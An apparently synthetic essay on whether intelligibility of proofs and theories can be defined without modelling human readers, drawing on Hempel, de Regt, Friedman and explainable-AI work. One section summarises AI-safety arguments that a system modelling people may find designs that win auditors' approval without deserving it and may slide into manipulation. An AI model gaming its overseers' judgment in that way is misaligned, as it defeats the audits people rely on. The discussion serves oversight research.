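# Whether intelligibility to people can be defined without modeling human cognition

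## What it would mean to define intelligibility without a model of people

The intelligibility of a result, theory or proof is the property that lets someone understand it and reason with it. A result can be true without being intelligible, and a computer can confirm a proof that no mathematician has managed to follow. Philosophers of science and mathematics disagree about whether intelligibility belongs to the result alone, as its length does, or depends on the reader, in the way that the same book is easy for one person and hard for another.

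A simple proof illustrates the difficulty. The whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, so the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. One way to prove this formula is by mathematical induction, which means showing that it holds for 1 and that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. For n = 1, the sum is 1, and (1 × 2)/2 is also 1. Now suppose the formula holds for some number k. The first k + 1 numbers then add up to k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1), which equals (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, the formula for k + 1. Since the formula holds for 1, it holds for 2, therefore for 3, and so on.

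The other proof writes the sum S twice, forwards and then backwards:

S = 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) + n

S = n + (n − 1) + … + 2 + 1

Each column adds up to n + 1, and there are n columns. So 2S = n(n + 1), and halving both sides gives the formula.

Both proofs are correct. According to Wilhelm's *Comparing Mathematical Explanations*, philosophers generally think the forwards-and-backwards proof explains more. Gila Hanna, who studies mathematics education, wrote in 1990 that the induction proof is acceptable but does not show why the sum is n(n + 1)/2. Lange's *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory* (2009) cites two opposing views. Philip Kitcher counted induction proofs as explanatory. James Robert Brown suspected that the step from n to n + 1 characterizes the natural numbers better than any other feature, and that an induction proof therefore gives more insight than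 a picture.

Lange thought this exchange of intuitions was unproductive and offered an argument instead. The induction could just as well start at 5, where the sum and the formula both give 15, and work upwards and downwards from there. If both versions explained the theorem, the case of 1 would help to explain the case of 5 and vice versa, which is circular. The two versions differ only in their starting point, so Lange concludes that neither explains the theorem. Dougherty (2017), in *What inductive explanations could not be*, disputes the argument. Whether or not it is right, the argument makes no reference to readers. Yet Lange also mentions a few psychological studies in which students tended to find induction proofs inadequate as explanations, which are evidence only about readers.

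### Correct, checkable and intelligible

A proof is correct when its conclusion follows from its premises, and checkable when a person or a program can confirm this by going through the steps. Wilhelm defines a proof of a theorem from a set of premises as a finite list of formulas that ends with the theorem. Every formula on the list must be an axiom of logic, one of the premises, or the result of applying modus ponens to two earlier formulas. Modus ponens, the only rule allowed, lets us infer "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". A person or a program can check such a list mechanically, without knowing what the symbols mean.

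Suppose a logician rewrites both proofs of the sum formula in this style. Both satisfy the definition, so whatever makes one more illuminating must be something the definition leaves out. D'Alessandro observes in *Explanation in Mathematics* that mathematicians distinguish proofs that explain a result from proofs that merely prove it. It is harder to say what the difference is. In *Understanding in Mathematics*, Hamami and Morris (2023) quote the mathematician Timothy Gowers admitting that it is not easy to say precisely what understanding a proof means.

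### Three questions in one

The question of whether intelligibility "needs a model of people" may be about the definition, the test for whether something meets the definition, or the method for producing results that meet it, and the answer can be different for each.

An audience-free definition of intelligibility refers only to the result and its subject matter. For example, a proof might be intelligible if it never splits into separate cases. A reader-relative definition refers to a reader or group of readers, and it can describe them in more or less detail. The description might be only a few numbers, such as how many items the reader can hold in memory and how many words the reader knows. The most detailed description would be a full account of the reader's mind, including everything they already believe and every habit of thought that would help or hinder understanding.

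Whether a definition of intelligibility mentions people is separate from whether the test for it involves them. A test might consist of inspecting a proof, calculating something from it, or trying it on people. A publisher might define a readable book as one that ten-year-olds can follow and still check manuscripts by calculating average sentence length, provided that earlier trials had shown that sentence length predicts whether ten-year-olds can follow a book. Conversely, the criterion "a single idea carries the whole proof" doesn't mention a reader, but the only known way to apply it may be to ask a mathematician, in which case the test still depends on human judgment.

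Even if every workable definition of intelligibility refers to a reader, it doesn't follow that every machine producing intelligible work must contain a human model, meaning a representation of how people think or behave. A chair is comfortable only for a body of a certain shape, yet the lathe that turned its legs contains no representation of bodies. Similarly, a program that searches for short proofs might produce proofs that people can follow while representing nothing about people. But a program whose target doesn't mention readers might still learn about them, because the knowledge helps it hit the target.

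### Explanation with and without an audience

Most of the philosophical literature is about explanation, which is closely related to intelligibility, and it offers two opposed positions. On an ontic account, something explains because of the facts it states, whether or not anyone comes to understand them. On an epistemic account, something explains only if some agent gains understanding from it. Suppose a report correctly traces a bridge's collapse to a cracked bolt, but is written in a language nobody alive can read. An ontic theorist would say the report explains the collapse, while an epistemic theorist would say it explains nothing until someone can learn from it.

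Craver, in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, defends the ontic conception of explanation against a large family of views that say scientists explain a phenomenon by bringing it under a general representation, such as a model or a schema. Bokulich (2016), in *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation*, argues that the ontic conception is fundamentally mistaken. In her view, scientists explain, in the first instance, a particular representation of a phenomenon within a research programme that has its own aims.

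An ontic account can do without a reader, but it defines explanation, not intelligibility. It allows a perfectly good explanation to be ten million pages long. Wilhelm's account of proofs is similar. He deliberately sets aside readers' background knowledge, cognitive capacities and culture, and looks for an objective relation between proofs that would be the basis for people's judgments about which proof explains more. He analyses this relation in terms of simplicity and structural depth, and leaves for another occasion whether people's judgments follow it.

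Carl Hempel, whose work set the terms of the modern debate, distinguished scientific explanation from making something intelligible to a person. On his best-known model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* sets out in detail, an explanation is a sound deduction with at least one law of nature among its premises. One explains where Mars will be next year by deducing its position from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, Hempel grants that explaining something to a person means making it plain and intelligible to that person. He calls this notion "pragmatic" because nobody can apply it without saying which person. A mathematician may not accept an argument that satisfies a beginner, and the beginner may not understand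 the mathematician's proof. Whether an explanation succeeds in this sense depends on the person's beliefs, intelligence, critical standards and quirks.

Hempel held that mathematics needs a concept of proof that applies without mention of anyone who might read it, and he wanted the same for scientific explanation. He recognized that how much explanation people need depends on what they already know. In an example he took from a newspaper, a man could not work out why his house grew cold whenever he watched television in winter. Learning that the set stood directly under the thermostat was enough, because he could infer that the set warmed the thermostat, which then shut off the heating. Someone who had never heard of thermostats would have needed far more explanation. Hempel thought such differences well worth studying, and pointed to Jean Piaget's research on what children of different ages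 accept as proof, but he did not want the concept of explanation to depend on them. When another philosopher, Michael Scriven, proposed that an explanation must connect its subject to what people understand in some "comprehensible" way, Hempel answered that the word does not belong to the vocabulary of logic.

People sometimes cite Hempel as an ally of audience-free definitions. About explanation, he is. About intelligibility he held the opposite, since he thought it varied from person to person and left it to psychology. (The labels can mislead here as well. For Hempel an explanation is an argument, as Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, recalls, and some philosophers call his account "epistemic" for that reason, although no audience appears in it.)

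Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, points out that Hempel also described understanding as the goal of explanation. If understanding varies with the person and the quality of an explanation does not, it is hard to see how providing understanding could make an explanation good. Hu suggests on Hempel's behalf that a good explanation is one that would give understanding to ideal scientists. They can tell whether each statement in the explanation is true, see whether the conclusion follows, and apply the theory elsewhere, and they were puzzled beforehand. Any two such scientists would agree on whether an explanation provides understanding.

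The repair brings readers back into the definition, as ideal scientists. Hu's list sets no limit on their memory or time, so a derivation of a million lines would suit them as well as one of ten. That may be acceptable in a definition of explanation but not in one of intelligibility, because a derivation's length is often the only thing that makes it unintelligible to people.

Almost everyone accepts that what is intelligible to one audience may not be to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the sun bending starlight, which the equations of general relativity may make clear only to a physicist. Philosophers disagree about what follows from this. De Regt (2009), in *The epistemic value of understanding*, argues against Hempel that science cannot achieve its aims without the pragmatic side of explanation, and de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach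 to Scientific Understanding*, tie intelligibility to a context that changes over time. Kitcher, by contrast, looked for understanding in unification, the derivation of many conclusions from few patterns of argument, which is a measure that doesn't refer to any reader.

An intermediate possibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as an open empirical question, is that people may find certain explanations satisfying because those explanations share some structural feature. Some experiments suggest this, since subjects preferred explanations that cite relationships that still hold when circumstances change. If such regularities were strong enough, a definition that doesn't refer to an audience could pick out what people understand, though only trials on people could show that it does.

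### Why anyone wants a definition without a reader

Hempel's motive was objectivity, and AI safety research has supplied another. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged their colleagues to work more on designs for advanced AI that don't use human models. They wanted alternatives to systems that learn human values from what people say, do or approve of, and to systems that imitate other parts of human thinking. One of their examples of a human model is a highly accurate learned predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome.

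Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns auditing. Suppose engineers want an AI system to design mass transit for a new city. They first run it on invented cities and review the designs, along with the arguments and metrics the system offers in their favour. If the system knows about transport and nothing about human judgment, designs that look good to the engineers probably are good. If it also knows what people approve of, it may have found designs that win approval without deserving it, and these may be easier to find than good ones. Kumar and Garrabrant explain this using mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's output and the human judgment that is supposed to test it, so the audit becomes less independent. They compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers, whose marks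 reveal less about knowledge of the subject as they rise.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out human models does not make the audit fully independent. Engineers who reject bad designs and rebuild the system until its designs pass are themselves selecting for whatever gets past them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that optimizes against a model of its judges. They also worry that a system with a good psychological model of people is only a small change away from one that manipulates them, and that a programming error could make that change.

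Intelligibility is not their topic, but the audit depends on it, because engineers can judge only the arguments they can follow. If asking for followable arguments means giving the system a model of its readers, the request undermines the audit it should support. An audience-free definition would remove this particular conflict, because the engineers could state what they want entirely in terms of the output.

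An obvious objection is that information about people will get into the system anyway. Kumar and Garrabrant raised a version of this themselves, arguing that information about useful behaviour comes from human preferences, so it is unclear how to make good use of a system that ignores them. One comment on their post restated the objection in terms of bits. An AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves that number. The comment argued that the most useful systems will hold the most such bits, and that a system with a great many of them understands people well, whether or not anybody intended it to.

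Garrabrant later discussed this with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, in a conversation published in 2021. Shah thought the amount of human modelling depends mostly on the task, with little for physics and a lot for sales. But they realized that it also depends on the kind of feedback used in training. People can judge a system's results alone, which in physics can be largely independent of people, or they can also judge the process that led to the results. Shah suggested that there may be no neat way to judge a process independently of people, in which case this feedback would contain a lot of information about the people who give it. He guessed that for a physics system it would increase the information about people tenfold, though he admitted to making up the number. A demand for intelligible reasoning is a demand about process, so if Shah is right, training a system to meet it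 would give the system much more information about people than judging results alone.

By then Garrabrant's reasons had changed, and he now valued having a boundary that overseers could police. He thought it barely possible, with years of effort, to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but he saw no hope of telling a system that thinks about people honestly from one that is trying to manipulate them. Shah was more optimistic about oversight and gave much better odds to approaches that rely on it, and the two did not resolve their disagreement.

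### Explicit and implicit human models

Garrabrant's boundary is hard to police because human models can be implicit. An explicit human model is a part that builders put into a system to represent people, such as the yes-or-no predictor. An implicit one is information about people that a system absorbs from its material without anyone asking for it. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. The amount varies greatly with the source. They judge that a system trained on text and video made by people is far more likely to end up with a human model than one trained in a program-generated virtual world.

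A definition can contain a hidden model of people in the same way. Suppose someone defines an intelligible proof as one that takes up at most five pages in standard mathematical notation. This definition doesn't mention a reader, and a computer could apply it. But the five-page limit suits human patience, so it is a minimal description of a reader, and mathematicians developed the notation for their own use.

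People disagree about how hard to look for such traces. One commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's post held that practically every set of concepts in use is implicitly human, except possibly quantum field theory. Measuring an AI system's side effects, for instance, requires grouping together states of the world that differ only in trivial ways, and what counts as trivial generally depends on what people value. Another commenter replied that a standard only fundamental physics can meet is the wrong standard. The aim was to avoid particular dangers, such as manipulation, and a concept does not carry those dangers merely because people invented it. By that test the five-page limit is harmless, since a system could obey it without knowing anything about how to fool people. A list of the kinds of argument that readers accept without checking would not be harmless, since a system could use it to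 fool them.

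## Philosophical arguments that intelligibility depends on the reader's skills

De Regt and Dieks explicitly defined intelligibility relative to the reader. They proposed that a scientific theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if those scientists can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without performing exact calculations. Werner Heisenberg had described physicists' understanding in similar terms in 1927. *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024) quotes him as writing that physicists believe they understand a theory when they can think through its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and have checked that applying it never produces a contradiction.

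### The heated gas

De Regt and Dieks illustrate their criterion with the kinetic theory of gases, which describes a gas as a vast number of molecules flying about and bouncing off the walls of their container. The hotter the gas, the greater the average energy of the molecules' motion. The pressure is the force per unit area that their collisions exert on the walls.

Suppose someone heats the gas in a sealed steel bottle. The molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Now suppose a piston squeezes the gas into half the space while its temperature stays the same. The molecules move no faster, but they have less far to travel between walls, so they hit them more often and the pressure rises again. Anyone who can reason like this can work out roughly what the gas laws predict without calculating anything.

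The exact calculation gives the size of the pressure rise. For N molecules of mass m in a volume V, the pressure is Nm⟨v²⟩/3V, where ⟨v²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds. The speed is squared because faster molecules hit the walls both more often and harder. Heating the gas from 300 to 600 kelvin doubles ⟨v²⟩, so typical speeds increase by a factor of about 1.41. The molecules then hit the walls about 1.41 times as often and 1.41 times as hard, which doubles the pressure. A student could get the same answer by putting numbers into the formula, with no idea of molecules hitting walls, but this would be no sign that the student found the theory intelligible. De Regt and Dieks think the rough reasoning normally comes first and shows physicists which calculations are worth doing.

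### Qualities of the theory and skills of the user

In a 2017 book, de Regt defined intelligibility as the value that scientists attach to the cluster of qualities that make a theory easier to use in at least one of its representations. These qualities include simplicity, the mention of causes, and visualizability, meaning how easily people can picture what the theory describes. They belong to the theory, but whether they help depends on its users' skills. De Regt also proposed a criterion for understanding phenomena: scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is internally consistent.

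De Haro and de Regt (2018) argue in *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?* that explaining something requires a theory that one finds easy to use, because someone has to apply the theory. To apply quantum mechanics to a real hydrogen atom, for example, a physicist has to build a model of the atom, deciding what to leave out and what to approximate. No set of rules settles those decisions, and physicists learn to make them through training and practice. De Haro and de Regt therefore treat understanding as a relation between a theory, a phenomenon and a person who uses the theory to understand the phenomenon.

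De Haro and de Regt distinguish understanding a phenomenon from knowing its cause. A student who says that the planet is warming "because of the greenhouse effect" has named the right cause. But if he can't work out what the greenhouse effect would lead to in a particular case, they would say he doesn't understand why the planet is warming.

### Pictures, mechanisms and training

Most of the evidence that scientists with different skills need different qualities in a theory comes from the history of physics. In 1925 Heisenberg developed matrix mechanics, the first full version of quantum mechanics. It related measurable quantities, such as the frequencies of the light that atoms emit, but gave no picture of what happens inside an atom. Physicists in the Copenhagen circle received it enthusiastically, and most others ignored it. Using it to explain even the spectrum of hydrogen, the simplest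 atom, was extremely complicated. Erwin Schrödinger's rival theory, wave mechanics, represented atoms by waves and made the hydrogen spectrum fairly easy to derive. Schrödinger thought that people cannot change their habit of thinking in space and time, and cannot understand anything that doesn't fit that way of thinking.

De Haro and de Regt accept that the wave picture helped most physicists but deny that understanding requires a picture. The picture also failed for more than one particle, because the wave for n particles exists in an abstract space of 3n dimensions, which is six for just two electrons.

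The two theories differed in mathematical difficulty as well as in visualizability, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of visualizability. A defender of audience-free definitions could also argue that, since the two theories turned out to be mathematically equivalent, one notation may simply have been more intelligible than the other to any reader.

The history of Feynman diagrams is harder to explain in that way. In 1948 Richard Feynman introduced simple line drawings that help physicists calculate how particles interact. The existing mathematical formulation of the theory, by Julian Schwinger and Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, was abstract and hard to visualize. At first the diagrams confused physicists, who disagreed about how to interpret and use them. Some years later nearly everybody used them. De Haro and de Regt point out that using the diagrams well takes skills that physicists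 acquire only by apprenticeship and practice. A definition that mentions only the theory and its notation has trouble explaining why the same diagrams became more useful as physicists learned those skills.

Mechanism, the idea that nature works by bodies pushing on one another, has been as uneven a guide as visualizability. Lord Kelvin said that the test of understanding a subject in physics was whether we could make a mechanical model of it (quoted in Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022, *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*). Yet De Haro and de Regt observe that if Newton had kept strictly to Descartes's version of mechanism, he would have lacked the concepts to formulate a law of gravity acting at a distance.

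*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison from historical periods to nine present-day disciplines. Astrophysicists cannot easily trace the results of their star simulations back to the assumptions. Some make the connection by imagining how the star evolves, while others prefer a long mathematical derivation. Engineers reason about a building's weak points from a coloured map of its stresses, without repeating the computation behind the map. Psychologists may need to imagine being in their subjects' position.

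The same survey found that scientists in nearly every field value visualizability. De Haro and de Regt had already called visualization "contingently dominant", meaning that many scientists prefer it but could do without it. This suggests that intelligibility may vary less between readers than the historical cases imply. If almost all scientists do better with theories they can picture, part of what makes a theory intelligible may depend on being human rather than on being a chemist or an engineer. The evidence is thin, since the survey only describes each field briefly and did not measure anyone's performance. Even if the suggestion is right, the definition would still be relative to readers, though to a very large group of them.

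*A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (2024) proposes a measure of intelligibility that mentions no reader, and presents it as a special case of de Regt's criterion. The measure scores the statements of a mathematical theory by comparing the number of constants that scientists must measure with the number of variables that represent real features of the world. A statement with no measured constants gets the maximum score of 1.

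But the measure seems to miss what de Regt wanted to capture. Einstein's equations for empty space, in their original form, contain no measured constants, yet very few people can say what follows from them. The counting also depends partly on context. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* notes that mass may be a constant when predicting the motion of a pendulum and a variable when predicting how mass turns into energy.

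### Theories that are intelligible and false

J. D. Trout, who works in philosophy and psychology, thinks that philosophers of science should not rely on understanding. In 2002 he argued that the sense of understanding comes partly from overconfidence and from hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one could have predicted it. As *Understanding Physics* (2021) summarizes his argument, scientists throughout history have felt that they understood things when their explanations were wrong. For Trout, genuine understanding depends on having a correct or nearly correct explanation, whatever it feels like.

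In reply, de Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, defended a pragmatic conception of understanding, judged by what scientists can do with a theory. A physicist who feels certain about gases but predicts that heating a sealed bottle will lower its pressure fails this test. Trout's evidence is more damaging to definitions that rely on readers' own reports of whether they have understood.

Kareem Khalifa, a philosopher of science, had a different worry about truth. A just-so story, an explanation made up to fit the known facts, may be easy to use, agree with the observations and contain no contradiction. It would then satisfy de Regt's conditions for understanding a phenomenon, although it is hard to see what understanding it gives.

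De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, partly separates understanding from truth by holding that the crucial condition for understanding is a theory's intelligibility. He therefore counts idealized and even fictional models as sources of understanding. He has applied this view to eighteenth-century chemists, who explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Metals gain weight when they turn to powder in hot air, which is hard to explain if they are losing something, but these chemists cared more about the properties of substances than about their weights. De Regt thinks phlogiston theory was intelligible to them and gave them some understanding of combustion. It has since become less intelligible because chemists now learn to think about what substances are made of.

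This criterion seems right for intelligibility, though many people will find it too generous as an account of understanding. Students can follow a false theory and reason with it, and historians of science routinely do. The just-so stories are a problem for the claim that an intelligible theory that fits the data explains something, but they don't undermine the criterion for intelligibility.

Khalifa also asked what it means for an explanation to be "based on" a theory. De Regt excludes intelligent design because its principles do not lead to specific explanations that fit the facts. But he accepts psychology and sociology, whose principles he describes as loosely circumscribed, and Khalifa could not see why these were in better standing. Lawler, in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, also reports Khalifa's complaint that the idea is too broad. In 2026 de Regt and colleagues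 relaxed this requirement, following a suggestion from Daniel Kostić and Khalifa. They now require only that an explanation involve an intelligible representation of the phenomenon, so on their view a model can provide understanding even if scientists built it without a theory.

Steffen Ducheyne, a historian and philosopher of science, tested the original criterion on the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens. Huygens believed that bodies act on one another only by contact, and he thought Newton's universal attraction absurd. Yet he could follow Newton's reasoning qualitatively and quantitatively. Ducheyne concluded that the criterion is too strong, because it makes understanding depend on whether the scientist's skills fit the theory's virtues. Scientists can understand one another even when they disagree about how the world works and what counts as a proper explanation.

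De Haro and de Regt's position suggests a reply. They reject the idea that a theory must describe the world in some preferred way before anyone can understand it. On this view, Newton's theory was intelligible to Huygens because he had the skills to use it, even though he objected to the kind of world it described. The reply has the odd consequence that a theory can be intelligible to someone who thinks it makes no sense. But this also makes the criterion objective, because whether Huygens could use the theory does not depend on his opinion of it.

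### Grasping a correct explanation

Michael Strevens and Khalifa treat correct explanations, rather than skills, as central to understanding. According to Strevens, someone understands a phenomenon scientifically if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. Khalifa thinks that understanding improves as a person grasps more of the correct explanations of a phenomenon and the connections between them, and as that grasp comes to resemble scientific knowledge. For him, correctly believing that one thing explains another is enough for minimal understanding, so the student who mentions the greenhouse effect understands a little. In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, Wei (2026) builds a formal logic around Khalifa's scale, which rises from minimal understanding to everyday understanding, then to a typical scientist's understanding, and towards an ideal limit.

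On this view, understanding requires that an explanation be correct, which doesn't depend on the reader, and that the reader be able to grasp it, which does. Intelligibility concerns the second requirement, so even if Strevens and Khalifa are right about understanding, they have not defined intelligibility independently of the reader.

Much then depends on what grasping is, and the answers tend to involve skills. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, cites recent work in which Strevens treats grasping as a kind of ability. In 2012, Khalifa objected that de Regt's discussion of Hempel amounted to saying that people need deductive reasoning skills to understand a deductive explanation, and he doubted that anyone needed a theory of understanding to tell them so. This is a fair complaint about how much de Regt's theory adds, but in making it Khalifa concedes that the skills are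 necessary.

The two sides have since moved closer. In *Should friends and frenemies of understanding be friends?*, Khalifa says that de Regt's account improves his account of how scientists consider possible explanations, and that his own account of how they compare explanations improves on de Regt's.

According to the epistemologist Stephen Grimm, to grasp how something works is to see how its parts depend on one another, so that one can anticipate what would happen if one of them changed. For example, someone who grasps why heating a sealed bottle raises the pressure can also say that if half the gas leaked out, the pressure at the same temperature would fall by half, because half as many molecules would hit the walls. This is close to de Regt's criterion, except that Grimm also requires the person's picture to be reliably connected to the way the world is.

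In 2008 Grimm asked why some facts puzzle people and others do not. He answered that we feel a need for an explanation when our existing picture of the world contains other ways that things might have been. For example, someone who has only ever seen water freeze may find nothing to explain about ice floating on a pond. Someone who knows that solid wax sinks in melted wax, and that most other solids sink in their own liquids, will wonder why ice is different. Learning that water expands when it freezes satisfies the second person, but the first never wondered why ice floats.

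On Grimm's account, understanding is only partly relative to an audience. A person's picture of the world determines which questions arise and what would settle them, but it doesn't affect why ice floats. *Understanding Physics* therefore discusses both Grimm's and de Regt's accounts as candidates for an objectivist theory of understanding.

De Regt's criterion for intelligibility refers to what readers can do. If Grimm is right, whether an explanation helps them also depends on what they believe, especially on which alternatives they take seriously. A writer who knew everything about readers' skills but nothing about their beliefs might still answer the wrong question.

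### Opacity and the audience in explainable AI

Some definitions from work on computers similarly depend on a reader. In 2009 Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who studied computer simulations, defined a process as opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent doesn't then know everything about the process that is relevant to knowledge. The process is essentially opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know all of this.

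On the first definition, a process can stop being opaque to someone who studies it while remaining opaque to everyone else. The second definition depends on what the agent is like, but applying it may require very little information about the agent. Suppose a simulation runs through a million billion steps, all of them relevant. A person checking one step per second would need more than thirty million years. This argument uses only a reading speed and the length of a human life, with no account of how people think.

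Researchers in explainable AI, who try to make the workings of computer models understandable to people, have recently also included the audience in their definitions. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) define an explanation of a model as a representation of it in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. They call a model explainable if it has an accurate representation that uses a language the audience can understand and achieves the purpose.

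Merry and colleagues' method breaks a model down into small operations, then states what each group of operations does and gives evidence for that claim. One part of a medical model might calculate risk from age by the formula β₁(age − 50)² + β₀. The claim would be that risk follows a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at age 50. The evidence would be that the slope, 2β₁(age − 50), is zero at 50 and the curve bends upwards as long as β₁ is positive. Someone must also explain how the model combines its parts, for instance whether it adds the risk from age to the risk from blood pressure or multiplies the two. Merry and colleagues apply the method to PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that doctors in New Zealand use.

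A program could check that the explanations cover every operation and every combination. But Merry and colleagues' definition also requires that people can comprehend each claim and that the evidence comes from a method the intended audience accepts. They don't say what makes a claim comprehensible, and they leave whoever applies the definition to specify the audience.

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compare four earlier definitions of an explanation and find that all of them include an audience, either an individual addressee or a target group. They define an explanation as a piece of information that helps a representative of a target group understand something, in a context and with a goal. The representative has the background knowledge and processing capabilities characteristic of the group. For a smart coffee machine, one of their examples, the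 target groups might be its users, the people who repair it and the people who write its software.

The representative may be a real coffee machine owner on whom the engineers try out an explanation, or an imaginary one whom they describe by listing what such owners know and how much they can take in. In the second case, the engineers are using a model of a human.

Wei's logic shows that a reader-relative definition does not need to describe mental processes. For each agent, it records what the agent cannot rule out and which explanations are available to that agent in each possible situation. Earlier versions used one record of explanations for all agents. The logic also ranks explanations by grade, so it can express that one person understands something better than another does. Agents differ in which explanations they have, but the logic does not account for these differences.

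### Testing readers without modelling them

Even if intelligibility depends on skills, defining it does not necessarily require a theory of how people think. A driving examiner can find out who is able to drive without knowing how the brain controls the hands. De Regt's criterion works in much the same way. A teacher can find out whether kinetic theory is intelligible to a class of students by asking them what will happen to the pressure in the heated bottle and seeing whether they get it right without a calculation.

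Krenn and colleagues, who study how computers might contribute to scientific understanding, chose the criterion because it allows them to judge from the results whether scientists have understood an idea, without inspecting their methods. In one of their examples, a computer search found that, under high pressure, ammonia forms alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ instead of a dense phase of ordinary ammonia, NH₃. Chemists recognized this as spontaneous ionization, a process they already knew from acids and bases. They could then apply the idea to other materials under high pressure without running simulations, which Krenn and colleagues count as new understanding.

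*Understanding Understanding* (2024) goes further and defines understanding entirely by how well someone answers questions. It defines the subject to be understood as a set of questions, some of which may carry more weight than others, and scores each answer from 0 to 1. The definition applies equally to people and machines, regardless of how they arrive at their answers.

People who pass such tests may not know how they do it. Stuart cites a four-year study of ecologists, who often developed the relevant skills before anyone had made the corresponding methods explicit. If the researchers had waited for a theory of those skills, they would have missed understanding that the ecologists already had.

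A test of this kind can also be objective. It is a fact that chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to people. It is likewise a fact that a particular group of students, at a particular time, can or cannot say what follows from kinetic theory, and both they and their teacher may be mistaken about it. Specifying the audience deals with the variation that worried Hempel, but it leaves as many kinds of intelligibility as there are audiences.

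The audience can also be a group. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) describes scientific understanding partly as people's ability to explain the claims, assumptions, methods and limitations of research, and to challenge or reject its claims. It adds that no single person holds this understanding. On such a view, one would have to test a research community to find out whether research is intelligible, and a perfect model of one member's mind would not be enough.

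Lawler points out that de Regt offers his criterion as a sufficient condition for intelligibility, not a necessary one, and de Regt and colleagues repeated this in 2026. A theory might therefore be intelligible even to scientists who fail the criterion. Lawler also thinks that recognizing a theory's consequences is a manifestation of intelligibility rather than a condition for it, much as a good exam answer shows knowledge but isn't what knowledge consists in. If she is right, meeting the criterion shows that a theory is intelligible to someone but doesn't explain what its intelligibility is.

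The words "without performing exact calculations" cause another problem, because they concern how people reach an answer. A student who was very quick at arithmetic could work out the pressure from the formula and pretend to have seen it intuitively. The teacher can prevent this by taking away pens and paper and allowing ten seconds, but the time limit works only because people can't do long calculations in their heads that fast. The test therefore depends on a small fact about human minds. The limit would be useless for testing a computer, which can do billions of calculations in ten seconds. Krenn and colleagues hope that machines will one day understand science by the same standard, but a machine's results alone would not show whether it had.

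On Stuart's account, understanding requires more than performing a task correctly. He distinguishes skills, such as spotting a tumour in an X-ray, from mere abilities, such as seeing what is in front of you. People learn skills and have some control over them, and only skills can amount to understanding. To apply this distinction, an examiner would have to know something about how the person became able to do the task and how much control they have over it, which is much less than a theory of the mechanisms involved.

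Some philosophers want a theory of the mental processes involved in understanding. Newman's *Refining the Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* compares understanding an explanation to comprehending a story, and proposes a set of cognitive rules to model how a person comes to understand. If correct, the model would identify those processes, which de Regt's criterion isn't meant to do. Such a model could explain why a reader got stuck, and might predict which of two explanations would work better for readers who had seen neither.

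Such predictions matter most to someone who produces explanations. A textbook author with a class can test every draft on the students and keep the ones that work, without any theory of why they work. An author without a class must guess what readers will be able to follow. That guess relies on a model of the readers, which may be only the assumption that they know calculus and have an hour to spare.

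## Unification as a measure of understanding that names no reader

The philosophers Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher thought that understanding depends on something anyone could count in the science itself, without guessing about readers. They held that science gives understanding by deriving a great deal from very little, and they tried to define exactly how well a theory does this.

### Friedman's count of brute facts

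Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, agreed with Hempel that explanation should be objective but saw no reason to leave understanding to psychology. Hempel had called understanding "pragmatic", which Friedman pointed out can mean either that it concerns people's thoughts or that it varies from person to person. Rational belief concerns people's thoughts, but evidence that makes a belief rational does so for everyone. Friedman thought understanding could be objective in the same way, so that what is comprehensible would be constant for "a relatively large class of people".

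Friedman rejected the popular idea that explaining something means relating it to something familiar. Most people are familiar with refrigerators but don't know why they work, while physicists explain the familiar reflection of light by electromagnetic waves, which are much stranger. He also resisted Stephen Toulmin's view that scientists in each tradition regard certain phenomena as natural and explain the rest by relating them to those. On that view, understanding changes with the tradition, much as intelligibility does for de Regt. Friedman admitted that this might be the best account available, but he wanted to look for an objective one first.

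Friedman's own proposal starts from the kinetic theory of gases. If the theory only allowed physicists to derive the law relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature from the laws of mechanics, it would replace one brute fact (one we accept without explanation) with another. But the same laws of mechanics also yield the heat capacities of gases and Graham's law, which describes how fast gases diffuse, so one brute fact replaces three. The laws of mechanics also yield the orbits of the planets and the way objects fall near the earth. Friedman concluded that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept as brute, however strange the remaining ones are.

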